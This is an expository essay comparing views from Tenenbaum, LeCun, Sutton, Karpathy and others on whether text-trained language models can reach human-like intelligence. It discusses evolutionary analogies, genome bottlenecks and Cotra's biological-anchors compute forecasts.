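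Tenenbaum calls this route "growing up" and contrasts it with "scaling up", which starts with a simple method for finding patterns in data. Developers who scale up hope that world models, reasoning and social understanding will emerge once the system has enough data and compute. Tenenbaum thinks this bet is worth making for anyone with a trillion dollars, but he doubts that it will lead to human-like intelligence. His doubt extends beyond text to images and other sensory data. He denies that brains get these abilities by learning to predict patterns in such data, and on this he disagrees with LeCun.

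In Tenenbaum's alternative, a language model translates and a separate program does the reasoning. His example is a table with several tall stacks of red blocks near the centre and a few short stacks at the edge. Fewer than half of the blocks in the short stacks are yellow. The question is whether more red blocks or more yellow blocks will fall off if somebody bumps the table. Most people would say red, but they might say yellow if only one of the tall stacks had red blocks. With no picture to look at, they have to imagine the scene.

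The system first uses a language model to turn the description into a probabilistic program, one that makes a random choice wherever the description leaves something open. "Tall" might become a random height between five and eight blocks. Each run of the program produces one imaginary table that fits the description. A rough physics simulator, like those in video games, then bumps the table and works out which blocks fall off. If more red blocks than yellow fall in 70 runs out of 100, the system's answer is red, with a probability of 0.7.

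Tenenbaum and three colleagues averaged the results over a few translations and a few simulations of each. The averaged predictions matched people's judgments almost as well as those of an earlier system that worked from pictures of the blocks. The simulator needed no training on this question, and the same method can judge whether a tower is stable. Tenenbaum contrasts this with a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which language models that accept images could name the colours of blocks but struggled to predict whether a stack would stay up. The models in that study are now old. Tenenbaum's experiment also measured agreement with people, who can be wrong about falling blocks. Agreement with people is the right measure for a theory of the human mind, but it is only indirect evidence about how to build a capable machine.

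A second prototype goes further and builds a new model for each problem. Suppose that Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale in a canoe race, and we want to know how strong Sam is. Each athlete has a strength of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the pair with the higher total wins, and a coin toss settles ties. (These rules are invented and simpler than the prototype's.) Before the race, the chance that Sam has a strength of 3 is 33 per cent, and the win raises it to 49 per cent. Then somebody mentions that Kay had hardly slept. The system has to add tiredness to its model, and if tiredness halves Kay's strength, the chance that Sam's is 3 rises to 64 per cent, because Sam must have contributed more to the win.

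People volunteered facts of this kind in the experiment, including a stomach virus and an energy drink. Tenenbaum reports that the prototype's judgments were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. The comparison omits an obvious competitor, a language model that writes and runs such programs when they are useful. Tenenbaum thinks it is backward to treat language as the source of thought and everything else as a tool, but the experiment doesn't test whether it matters which part controls the other.

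The prototype also relies on text more than the slogan "growing up" suggests. Its language model proposes which factors matter and how they are related, for example, that stronger athletes may be more likely to put in extra effort. Much of its knowledge of the world therefore comes from predicting text, and the probabilistic program makes sure the system draws consistent conclusions from it. Tenenbaum also acknowledges that in every domain where his approach predicts human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the world model, which nobody does for a child.

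If Tenenbaum is right, text-based systems will continue to do very well in some areas but fail at easier tasks. They will also cope poorly with situations unlike their training data and be expensive to update. One of his examples is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high school students, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. A single model's scores can go out of date within months, so the prediction is that new gaps of this kind will keep appearing after developers close the old ones.

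### Core knowledge and how a model might get it

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) adopt Tenenbaum's contrast but reach a conclusion more favorable to language models. They focus on core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations that children have very early in life. A child who knows that a hidden toy still exists can build on that later when learning physics. Learning that spreading out a row of coins doesn't add any coins prepares a child for arithmetic.

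Luo and colleagues use core knowledge to explain two weaknesses of language models. The first, which they link to Moravec's paradox, is that models can fail on tasks that people find easy. The second is that a model may solve a hard problem and then fail when a small detail changes. They think the second weakness follows from the first, because advanced skills that don't rest on simple ones are fragile.

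Their main evidence comes from tests that psychologists designed for children. In the three-mountain task, a child looks at a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that shows what a doll on the other side would see. Children can do some tasks of this kind at three. OpenAI's GPT-4o did very badly at them, although it was close to human level at understanding people's intentions, which children learn at six or seven. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at taking another viewpoint. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results do not show what current models lack. But a skill that does not improve with scale is the kind of evidence that would support the perception-first view, and researchers can repeat the tests on each new generation of models.

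Luo and colleagues consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge. Human brains may have inborn structures for it that the models don't have. The models may have absorbed it from text, but in a form too scattered to use reliably. Or they may have learned in the wrong order, taking in abstract and simple ideas all at once, whereas a child begins with the simple ones. They argue that none of these reasons shows that the architecture of language models prevents them from having core knowledge. Even if people are born with it, another kind of learner might acquire it from data, and a system already good with words might have an advantage that babies lack.

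They propose to supply the missing knowledge through training data. A physics simulator would generate huge numbers of variations on the children's tests, with different mountains, dolls and viewpoints, to train a model that accepts images. If this worked, the scaling view would need only one more addition. But it would be hard to tell whether it had worked, because a model trained on thousands of versions of the three-mountain task could do well on another one without any general grasp of viewpoints. A fair test would need tasks of a quite different form.

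### Learning to predict the results of actions

LeCun agrees with Luo and colleagues that machines can learn basic knowledge of the physical world from data, but he wants to train them differently. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build world models. He argued at a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A later section examines this comparison.

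Video is harder to predict than text partly because a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video model can't do the same for every possible next frame. Even a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, the size that Chinchilla compressed, has about 10^4932 possible versions if each pixel can have 256 shades. A system can instead predict one pixel at a time, but most of its loss then comes from details such as the grain of a carpet or the exact position of every leaf on a tree. If somebody pushes a glass off a table, it is useful to predict that the glass will break, but where each splinter will land is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

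LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out the details. Training on a video clip goes as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the part of the clip that the system can see into a list of numbers, known as an embedding.
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part, such as the next few seconds, into another embedding.
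3. A third network, the predictor, estimates the second embedding from the first.
4. Training adjusts the predictor and the first encoder so that the estimate gets closer to the actual embedding.

Because the system never has to reproduce the pixels, its encoders can leave out what can't be predicted. The embedding of the falling glass might record that the glass ends up broken on the floor but omit the splinters. However, the encoders could also produce the same numbers for every clip, and then the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. Developers prevent this by, for example, making the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first or penalising embeddings that vary too little from clip to clip.

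The design also loses the link between prediction and compression that the scaling view rests on. Researchers can compare two language models by their loss on the same text, but a JEPA's error measures only how well it predicts numbers produced by its own encoder. Because a lower error may mean either a better model of the world or only an encoder that leaves more out, developers have to judge a JEPA by what it can do.

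To help a robot choose actions, the predictor also needs the robot's possible movements as input. The robot encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. A language model can also compare plans, but it learned mostly from descriptions of actions and seldom from records of which movement led to which result.

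Meta tested this approach on robots in 2025, before LeCun left. Its V-JEPA 2 system trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then pick up and move objects in laboratories that were new to it, although for longer tasks people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. Its success with so little robot data supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn much of what it needs in order to act by watching video. The result doesn't show that the same method could lead to language, mathematics or long-term planning, which LeCun's programme would also need to produce general intelligence. Dina reports that AMI raised $1 billion in its first round of funding, which could pay for a much larger test.

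LeCun's view implies that language models will keep doing well at exams and other work with symbols, and keep failing where success depends on predicting the physical effects of an action. If a system trained mainly on text learned to control an unfamiliar robot as quickly as a JEPA did, that would be strong evidence against his view.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton cares about whether a system has a goal and finds out if its actions achieve it. Such a system might be a robot, but it could also operate entirely on the internet and learn to route traffic better. His argument would therefore hold even if intelligence did not require physical perception.

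Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge helps at first but then holds progress back, and that the methods that win are general ones that improve with more computation. He names two, search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

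The essay also challenges Tenenbaum's approach, because it warns researchers not to build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, which closely match core knowledge. If the essay is right, probabilistic programs with a ready-made physics simulator will be surpassed, as the old chess programs were. Tenenbaum answers that a system could assemble small programs as it needs them and then discard them, so they need not be fixed or handwritten. His canoe-race prototype does some of this, but it uses a language model trained on human writing.

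In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They became much more capable by using enormous computing power to learn from the internet. But the internet is finite and consists of what people already know, so he expects reliance on it to limit the models. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as chess programs based on search overtook those based on handwritten knowledge.

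In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel objected that predicting trillions of tokens of text must require a world model. Sutton replied that the model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. When Patel pointed out that predicting the next token is a prediction, and that training corrects it, Sutton answered that the token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

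Suppose a chatbot advises somebody to restart a faulty router. The model learned this advice in pretraining because people had often written it, and the loss depended only on how well its predictions matched their words. Whether the routers worked afterwards made no difference unless somebody wrote that down too. If this user's router still doesn't work, the user may say so, and the chatbot can take that into account for the rest of the conversation. But its parameters stay the same, and it will give the next user the same advice.

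Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed, shows how feedback can work when the goal is far away. A chess program estimates its chance of winning as it plays. If capturing a bishop raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.65, training uses that increase to reinforce the capture long before the game ends. The result of the game can then correct the estimate. Sutton objects that pretraining on text has no equivalent of winning, so one answer can be better than another only by being more like what people write.

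The complaint fairly describes pretraining, but developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which supplies goals. Patel gave the example of models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a step follow from known rules, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned. His view therefore doesn't limit how good language models can become at mathematics, and their successes there aren't evidence against it.

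In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose systems that instead learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go.) The systems would act through computers or laboratory equipment and receive rewards that depend on what really happens. For instance, an expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is guessing whether the cake will be good, while somebody who has eaten the cake knows. If the reward comes from experts' guesses, a system can't discover a recipe that the experts would wrongly reject.

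Silver and Sutton argue that a system that had learned only from the writings of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one limited to the writings of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton predict that a system without such tests will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is. In April 2025 they also judged that models were nearing the limit of what they could learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science.

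The essay is less critical of language models than Sutton was in the interview. The change it proposes includes programs that run their own code and learn from the results. One of its main examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Many current language models already learn partly from experience in this way, so the essay's prediction applies most clearly to tasks whose results can't be checked like this.

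Sutton wants systems that keep learning while people use them, which current systems generally don't do. He thinks no amount of preparation can make up for this, because the world is far too complicated for any training set to cover. It contains billions of other minds, and each job has its own clients and habits. For the same reason he calls artificially generated training data "a big mistake", a criticism that would apply to the simulated lessons Luo and colleagues propose. He predicts that text-based systems will continue not to learn on the job as people and other animals do.

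Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, is trying to build systems that never stop learning. The main obstacle is that training a neural network on one new example tends to erase much of what it learned before. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learning speed, so that most hardly change, and continually adding new units with random settings, so that the network always has fresh ones to learn with. He considers the problem "totally curable" and hopes to show this within a couple of years.

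Sutton has also become less dismissive of language. In 2025 he told Patel that it was a "small veneer", and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and that people learn skills such as hunting seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton agreed that people learn this way but thought it a small addition to what all animals do. A year later he put the skilled use of language at 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence, an estimate not based on any measurement.

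Patel asked Sutton why developers shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said it has always gone badly in practice. He speculated that this was because researchers become attached to the human knowledge they started with. In 2026, Javed answered that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. But he thought developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the new algorithms learn how to learn while they are taking in the data. His answer doesn't rule out training that model on the same internet text.

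## Whether text training reverses evolution's order or borrows its results

The claim that language models reverse the order of evolution can be about when abilities appeared, which abilities depend on others, or what training rewards. Evolution's order is an objection to the scaling view only if later abilities depend on earlier ones, which is the hardest of the three claims to establish.

### What "reversed" can mean

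Language models have largely gained their abilities in the reverse of evolution's order. They could write fluently before they could interpret photographs, and controlling robots has come later still. But AI research as a whole had in effect already tried something like evolution's order. In Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, recalls that neural networks first became good at recognising images. From about 2013, researchers trained them to play video games by trial and error, and fluent language came after that. Karpathy now regards the years spent on games as a misstep.

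A later ability depends on an earlier one if it cannot work without it. Moravec claimed such a dependence when he wrote that human reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" much older knowledge of sensing and moving, in a passage that Zador (2019) quotes with approval in *A critique of pure learning*. We cannot infer dependence from the order in which abilities evolved, since an ability can come first without being needed for the next. Even a real dependence in animals may not apply to machines. A mouse's eye needs a blood supply, for example, but a camera does not. The dependence would count against the scaling view only if it held for anything that reasons.

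Animals acted for hundreds of millions of years without language, but in one case from Karpathy's own work, a machine needed language before it could learn to act. At OpenAI he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Developers now build these agents on top of a language model, which can already predict what a button marked "Submit" is likely to do. Web pages are full of words, so the example is weak evidence about physical tasks such as picking up a cup.

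The neuroscientist Zador, like Brooks, thought that language and reasoning might be fairly easy given a solid foundation. In 2019 he proposed mouse-level intelligence as a sensible next goal for AI, and judged that no neural network yet came close to a four-year-old in language or common sense. Within a few years, networks without any such foundation were writing essays and computer programs. They are good evidence against the claim that a machine must see and move like an animal before it can use language or reason at all. They don't rule out the weaker claim that without this foundation a machine's reasoning will stay unreliable or eventually stop improving. The weaker claim is the one that matters now, and nobody can test it by checking which abilities machines gained first.

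Evolution and language model training also reward different things. Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that animals became broadly competent because failing to find food, avoid predators or deal with others of their kind can kill them. A language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" faces no comparable threat. Its training rewards imitating text, then solving set problems, and increasingly pleasing users, so its abilities are uneven. He considers this difference in rewards the most important one between animals and language models because it "dictates asymptotics", meaning where each kind of intelligence ends up in the long run.

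That could be a good reason to doubt the scaling view, but it does not concern the order of learning. LeCun's systems begin with video, as evolution's order would suggest, yet they learn by prediction. A model that began with text can later learn by trial and error. Patel has argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. That description is fair, but the model is still rewarded for matching a person's words, so Patel's argument does not answer Sutton's complaint that the model never gets feedback on whether the words were right.

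### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, sets out the shortcut view in reply to Sutton, who wants a single algorithm that learns everything from its own experience. People who think such an algorithm is possible usually cite animals and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go without seeing any human games. Karpathy answers that Go is a simple, closed world, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and that animals do not start from scratch.

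A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do so that soon if it began by moving its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning system with no prior training would. Karpathy concludes that evolution has already set up most of the circuits for running and somehow encoded them in the zebra's DNA. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and most of the rest is fine adjustment of something that already works.

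An untrained artificial network is like a zebra without those circuits. An occasional reward gives very little guidance on how to set any of its billions of parameters. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they first train the network to predict documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this stage, pretraining, "our crappy evolution." It corrects the network at every token, and after trillions of these corrections the network can do enough for trial and error to start working.

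He calls the result a ghost, because it is an imperfect imitation of humanity made from human documents. Further training may make ghosts more like animals. Or they may always differ from animals, as planes differ from birds, and still change the world.

Zador had rejected the comparison with planes six years earlier. A plane is faster than a bird and carries more, but it cannot dive for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a specific set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match them. Those abilities include language and mathematics, and networks very unlike brains have since become good at both. Zador's argument now has to rest on the other abilities, such as loading a dishwasher, which he also mentioned.

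Karpathy concedes several of Sutton's points. People write the pretraining text, choose the examples for later training and design the reinforcement learning tasks, so human habits affect the system at every stage. Starting with human examples can also be a handicap, as when AlphaZero beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had first learned from human games. He also accepts that the supply of text is finite. Patel, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, answers this last point by arguing that fossil fuels are finite too, and burning them did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

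Someone can therefore hold the shortcut view and still be very sceptical about scaling. Karpathy values pretraining as a practical way to begin, but he told Patel in 2025 that models still lacked important abilities, including remembering what someone had told them.

### Training as a kind of evolution

Karpathy says pretraining does for language models what evolution does for animals. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), go further and argue that training is a form of evolution and that calling it learning is a mistake. In their account, human text is the environment, selection favours whatever predicts that text well, and each adjustment of the parameters is a small mutation. The network's design acts as a "digital genome" that limits what the model can become.

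The linguists Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro want to know what language models imply about how children learn language. Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they can't shorten "dat is" in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). Children follow this rule although no parent teaches it. Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Other researchers reply that language models learn grammar without any inborn knowledge of it, so children could do the same. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think this compares the wrong things. If training corresponds to the evolution of the human capacity for language, a trained model corresponds to a newborn, and its abilities don't show how much a newborn has to learn.

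If they are right, a trained model should pick up an unfamiliar human language from fairly little text, as a child does, but have trouble with an artificial language that breaks the rules all human languages share.

It is also a reply to the criticism that a model needs thousands of times more words than a child. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that a person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a figure they got from ChatGPT. A non-stop reader could manage 130 million words a year, which would bring the figure down to about 1,600 years. Both figures are far longer than a childhood but very short compared with the history of a species.

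The comparison has several flaws, however. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as blind variation and selection in a population. Training normally involves one model, and the changes are not blind, because the training procedure calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. They are also wrong that a model goes through more generations than life on Earth has. Chinchilla's developers used at least 1.5 million tokens for each update, so the model had fewer than a million updates. Life has had billions of generations even if cells divided only once a year.

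Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which discusses whether AI abilities might suddenly jump, describes a more basic difference between evolution and training. Evolution adjusts genomes. Each genome produces a brain that learns over a lifetime, and that learning is lost when the animal dies. A zebra that discovers where the lions drink, for example, cannot pass this on in its genes. Training adjusts the network that will do the work, and developers don't wipe it between steps, so a fact that a model learns in the first week can still be there at the end.

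Zador had already suggested calling network training "supervised evolution", though he added that the name might be as inaccurate as "learning". In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, places pretraining between human evolution and human learning, noting that a model starts with random parameters and a brain doesn't. In another Patel interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever sees similarities to both evolution and childhood but thinks pretraining has no real human equivalent. These descriptions are vaguer than van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's but fit the facts better. The shortcut view requires only that pretraining can do some of evolution's job, possibly by a quite different method.

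### How much a genome can pass on

Patel put a more serious difficulty to Karpathy. He said that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a model with the knowledge itself. He argued that a genome is too small to specify a brain, and a comparison of their sizes supports him.

| What is stored | Approximate size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.75 |
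| Weights of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 140 |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 2,000 |
| Complete list of connections in a human brain | 460,000 |

The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold 2 bits per letter. The weights are a network's parameters, counted here at 2 bytes each. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), mentions models with up to trillions of parameters, so the third row is not an extreme case. The last row comes from Zador, who assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. Listing each of the 100 trillion connections takes about 37 bits, enough to pick out one neuron among 100 billion.

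The genome is therefore some 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, even if it were used for nothing else. It has to contain rules for growing them instead, such as which types of cell should connect. Pretraining doesn't have this limit, and Chinchilla's weights, which are nearly 200 times the size of the genome, specify every connection in the network. Karpathy accepted the point and described what DNA does as "miraculous compression".

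But rules can encode knowledge too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. Zador gives the example of closely related species of deer mice, which dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise young of the other, the young still dig like their biological parents. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) applies the idea to artificial networks by compressing a network's weights into a much smaller "genome", which then expands into a network that performs well without further training.

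Zador suspects that the genome's small size is an advantage. Because space is so limited, evolution may favour general-purpose wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. For instance, the visual cortex is wired much like the auditory cortex. By contrast, a developer who starts from a pretrained network usually copies all or most of its weights, including whatever they encode that is peculiar to the training data.

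Pretraining also has a bottleneck, though a much wider one. Patel calculates that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store about 0.07 bits per training token. Text compressed at Chinchilla's loss takes about 2.8 bits per token, so the weights could record at most 3 per cent of the training text. Karpathy compares their contents to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago. But 3 per cent of 15 trillion tokens is 450 billion tokens, enough to hold a great many facts.

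Karpathy replies to Patel that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and a way of learning. The model develops general procedures, such as working out a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts it stores often get in the way. While writing a small imitation of ChatGPT in 2025, he built his own version of a standard component, and the models helping him kept trying to use the standard one. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core. Mowshowitz doubts that knowledge and intelligence can be separated so neatly, since an equally bright person who knew far less would make worse decisions. Nobody has settled this by building the core, but the episode with the component is a fair example of the problems that starting with so much detailed knowledge can cause.

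### Results without the steps

The shortcut view depends on an inference about where text comes from. Evolution shaped the eyes, hands and brains of the people who wrote it, and these affected what they wrote. A model that learns to predict their writing might acquire some of what they knew without going through the process that taught them. Sutskever describes the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

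Suppose thousands of people in a town write directions for their friends. One says to turn left at the church and keep the river on the right, and another explains how to reach the church from the station. Someone who had never been there could draw a usable map from enough of these notes, because few layouts would fit them all. The mapmaker wouldn't have to learn the streets by walking them, as the writers did. The map might cover more of the town than any one writer knew. But it might not show that a flight of steps is slippery in the rain, if the people who use it slow down without thinking and so don't mention it.

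Most of what people write down is culture. Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives. People record proofs, laws and recipes in detail because nobody is born knowing them, but they rarely explain how to stay upright on a moving bus. So it is an exaggeration to say that a model trained on text borrows the results of evolution. It gets the results of culture directly, but those of biological evolution only where they happen to show in what people say.

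If the shortcut view is right, models trained on text should be best at what people have to teach one another and worst at what nobody needs to be taught. Moravec's paradox describes much the same pattern but explains it differently. For Moravec, seeing and moving are hard for machines because they take an enormous amount of computation. On the shortcut view, they are also hard because nobody has written down how to do them. If so, faster computers alone won't solve the problem, but recordings from cameras and robots might.

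*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the idea that much of a model's ability comes from its text. Patel and Han took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of the two. Improvements in the text made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. The tests were fairly easy, and the largest runs used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla, so the ratio may not hold for large systems. Supporters of scaling could also accept the result, since they have always wanted better data.

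The inference is weaker if people's reasoning relies on skills that they never write down. Missing unwritten wet-lab steps would only make a model a clumsy guide, but missing something that good judgment depends on would be much worse. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well, solve small puzzles and do fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks that people may use emotions built in by evolution to judge whether things are going well long before they know the final result. He isn't sure that a model could learn to do this from text.

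One half-remembered patient is weak evidence, but Sutskever had noticed something similar in the models of late 2025. They did very well on hard tests, then made baffling mistakes in ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

A defender of the shortcut view can answer that unwritten skills still leave traces in text. People write about plans they lost faith in and purchases they regretted, and predicting such passages well requires some sense of how things are going for the writer. Sutskever accepts that a model might acquire the missing judgment this way if it got enough out of pretraining. Text also doesn't have to supply everything. Once a model can occasionally complete a long job, reinforcement learning can teach it which approaches tend to fail, as Karpathy expects. This is a strong answer for work that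 a system can practise quickly and often, such as repairing software. It is less convincing for running a company, where one attempt takes years and the causes of failure are rarely clear.

The ability to learn is harder to explain. Models may need so much data because pretraining has to make up for evolution. Sutskever finds this explanation plausible for sight and movement. He believes that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But evolution had no time to prepare people for algebra or programming, and they learn these from far less material than models do. He infers that people have a better general method of learning. Evolution may have built that method, but text mostly records what people learned with it rather than how it works.

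Karpathy would point out that models develop their own method of learning from examples in a prompt. Amodei says they are very good at this when the prompt is long, up to a million tokens. But a model loses what it learns this way when the prompt ends, unless it saves it in written notes.

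## What evolution's computing cost implies for forecasts

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, so some forecasters use the computation it took as a reference point for AI. They estimate how many operations nervous systems performed over evolutionary history and when a developer could afford as many. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written while Cotra worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's central estimate for its arrival was 2050, which now looks late, but the evolutionary figure contributed little to the error.

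### From brains and worms to dates

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated the computation one person's brain performs from birth to about age 32. A brain might perform 10^15 operations a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. That is less than twice what Chinchilla's training took. Cotra doubted that developers could match a child's efficiency, partly because evolution may give babies a head start. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She therefore multiplied the 10^24 figure by about 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

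The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or on the order of 10^16 seconds. Cotra estimated the computation at any moment from nematodes, tiny worms of which perhaps 10^21 are alive at once. At 10^4 operations a second each, they perform 10^25 operations a second. All the human brains alive today perform slightly less, and for most of the period there were no humans. Multiplying 10^25 by 10^16 gives 10^41 operations in total.

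This number is very uncertain. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) used insects to estimate that the world contains 10^25 neurons. They calculated that a computer repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending mostly on how much detail a simulated neuron requires. Over the year, that is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's figure falls inside this range, but the range covers 13 powers of ten.

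For her other four anchors, Cotra assumes a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Three of them differ in horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A second of reading may be enough to judge a next-word prediction, but a business decision can take years to judge. For the fourth, she assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The table gives her weights, and the medians for these four anchors come from a summary by Epoch AI.

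| Anchor | Median operations needed | Weight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10^27 | 5 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10 |
| More than any of these | | 10 |

To get dates, Cotra estimated the largest training run anyone could afford in each future year. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that that year's computing budget covers. A budget of 3 × 10^34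 operations covers half of the weight on the medium-horizon anchor, more than half on each anchor that requires less computation and less than half on each that requires more. According to Epoch AI, the result was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

### The gap in 2026

Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the compute available for the largest runs has grown about 3.6 times a year. Extending PaLM's figure at that rate gives roughly 10^27 operations for the largest runs of late 2026. Companies seldom publish the number, so this extrapolation could easily be several times too high or too low.

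A run of that size is 1,000 times the raw lifetime anchor and one hundred-trillionth (10^-14) of the evolution anchor. At the worms' rate of 10^25 operations a second, it equals less than two minutes of evolution.

Cotra's requirements, however, assume the algorithms of 2020. Alexander puts the improvement since then at threefold a year, or about 700-fold over six years. A run of 10^27 operations today therefore does what would have taken about 7 × 10^29 in 2020, well past the median for the lifetime anchor. Cotra associates a transformative model with world economic growth of about 30 per cent a year, and growth has been nowhere near that. Either the lifetime median was too low or the economic effects are slow to arrive.

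Alexander attributes the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected about 30 per cent a year, relying largely on one study of image classifiers, but the actual figure was nearer 200 per cent. With growth in computing power included, she expected a 3.6-fold improvement each year, and developers achieved 10.7-fold. An improvement of 12 powers of ten takes about 22 years at the rate she expected and 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

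Alexander also found that the estimate barely changes if every anchor is dropped except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The evolution anchor therefore had little effect on the forecast date. It served mainly as an upper limit on the computation developers would probably need.

### Whether evolution's cost is a ceiling

Cotra gave a 90 per cent probability that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough even with the methods of 2020. Evolution was wasteful as a search for intelligence. Its populations were as large as their food supply allowed, and clever animals often died by accident, whereas an engineer could run fewer candidates and test them more fairly. AlphaStar's training used less computation than the worms perform in a second. If machines needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the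 earliest jellyfish-like animals. The example is a little unfair, because AlphaStar began by imitating human players.

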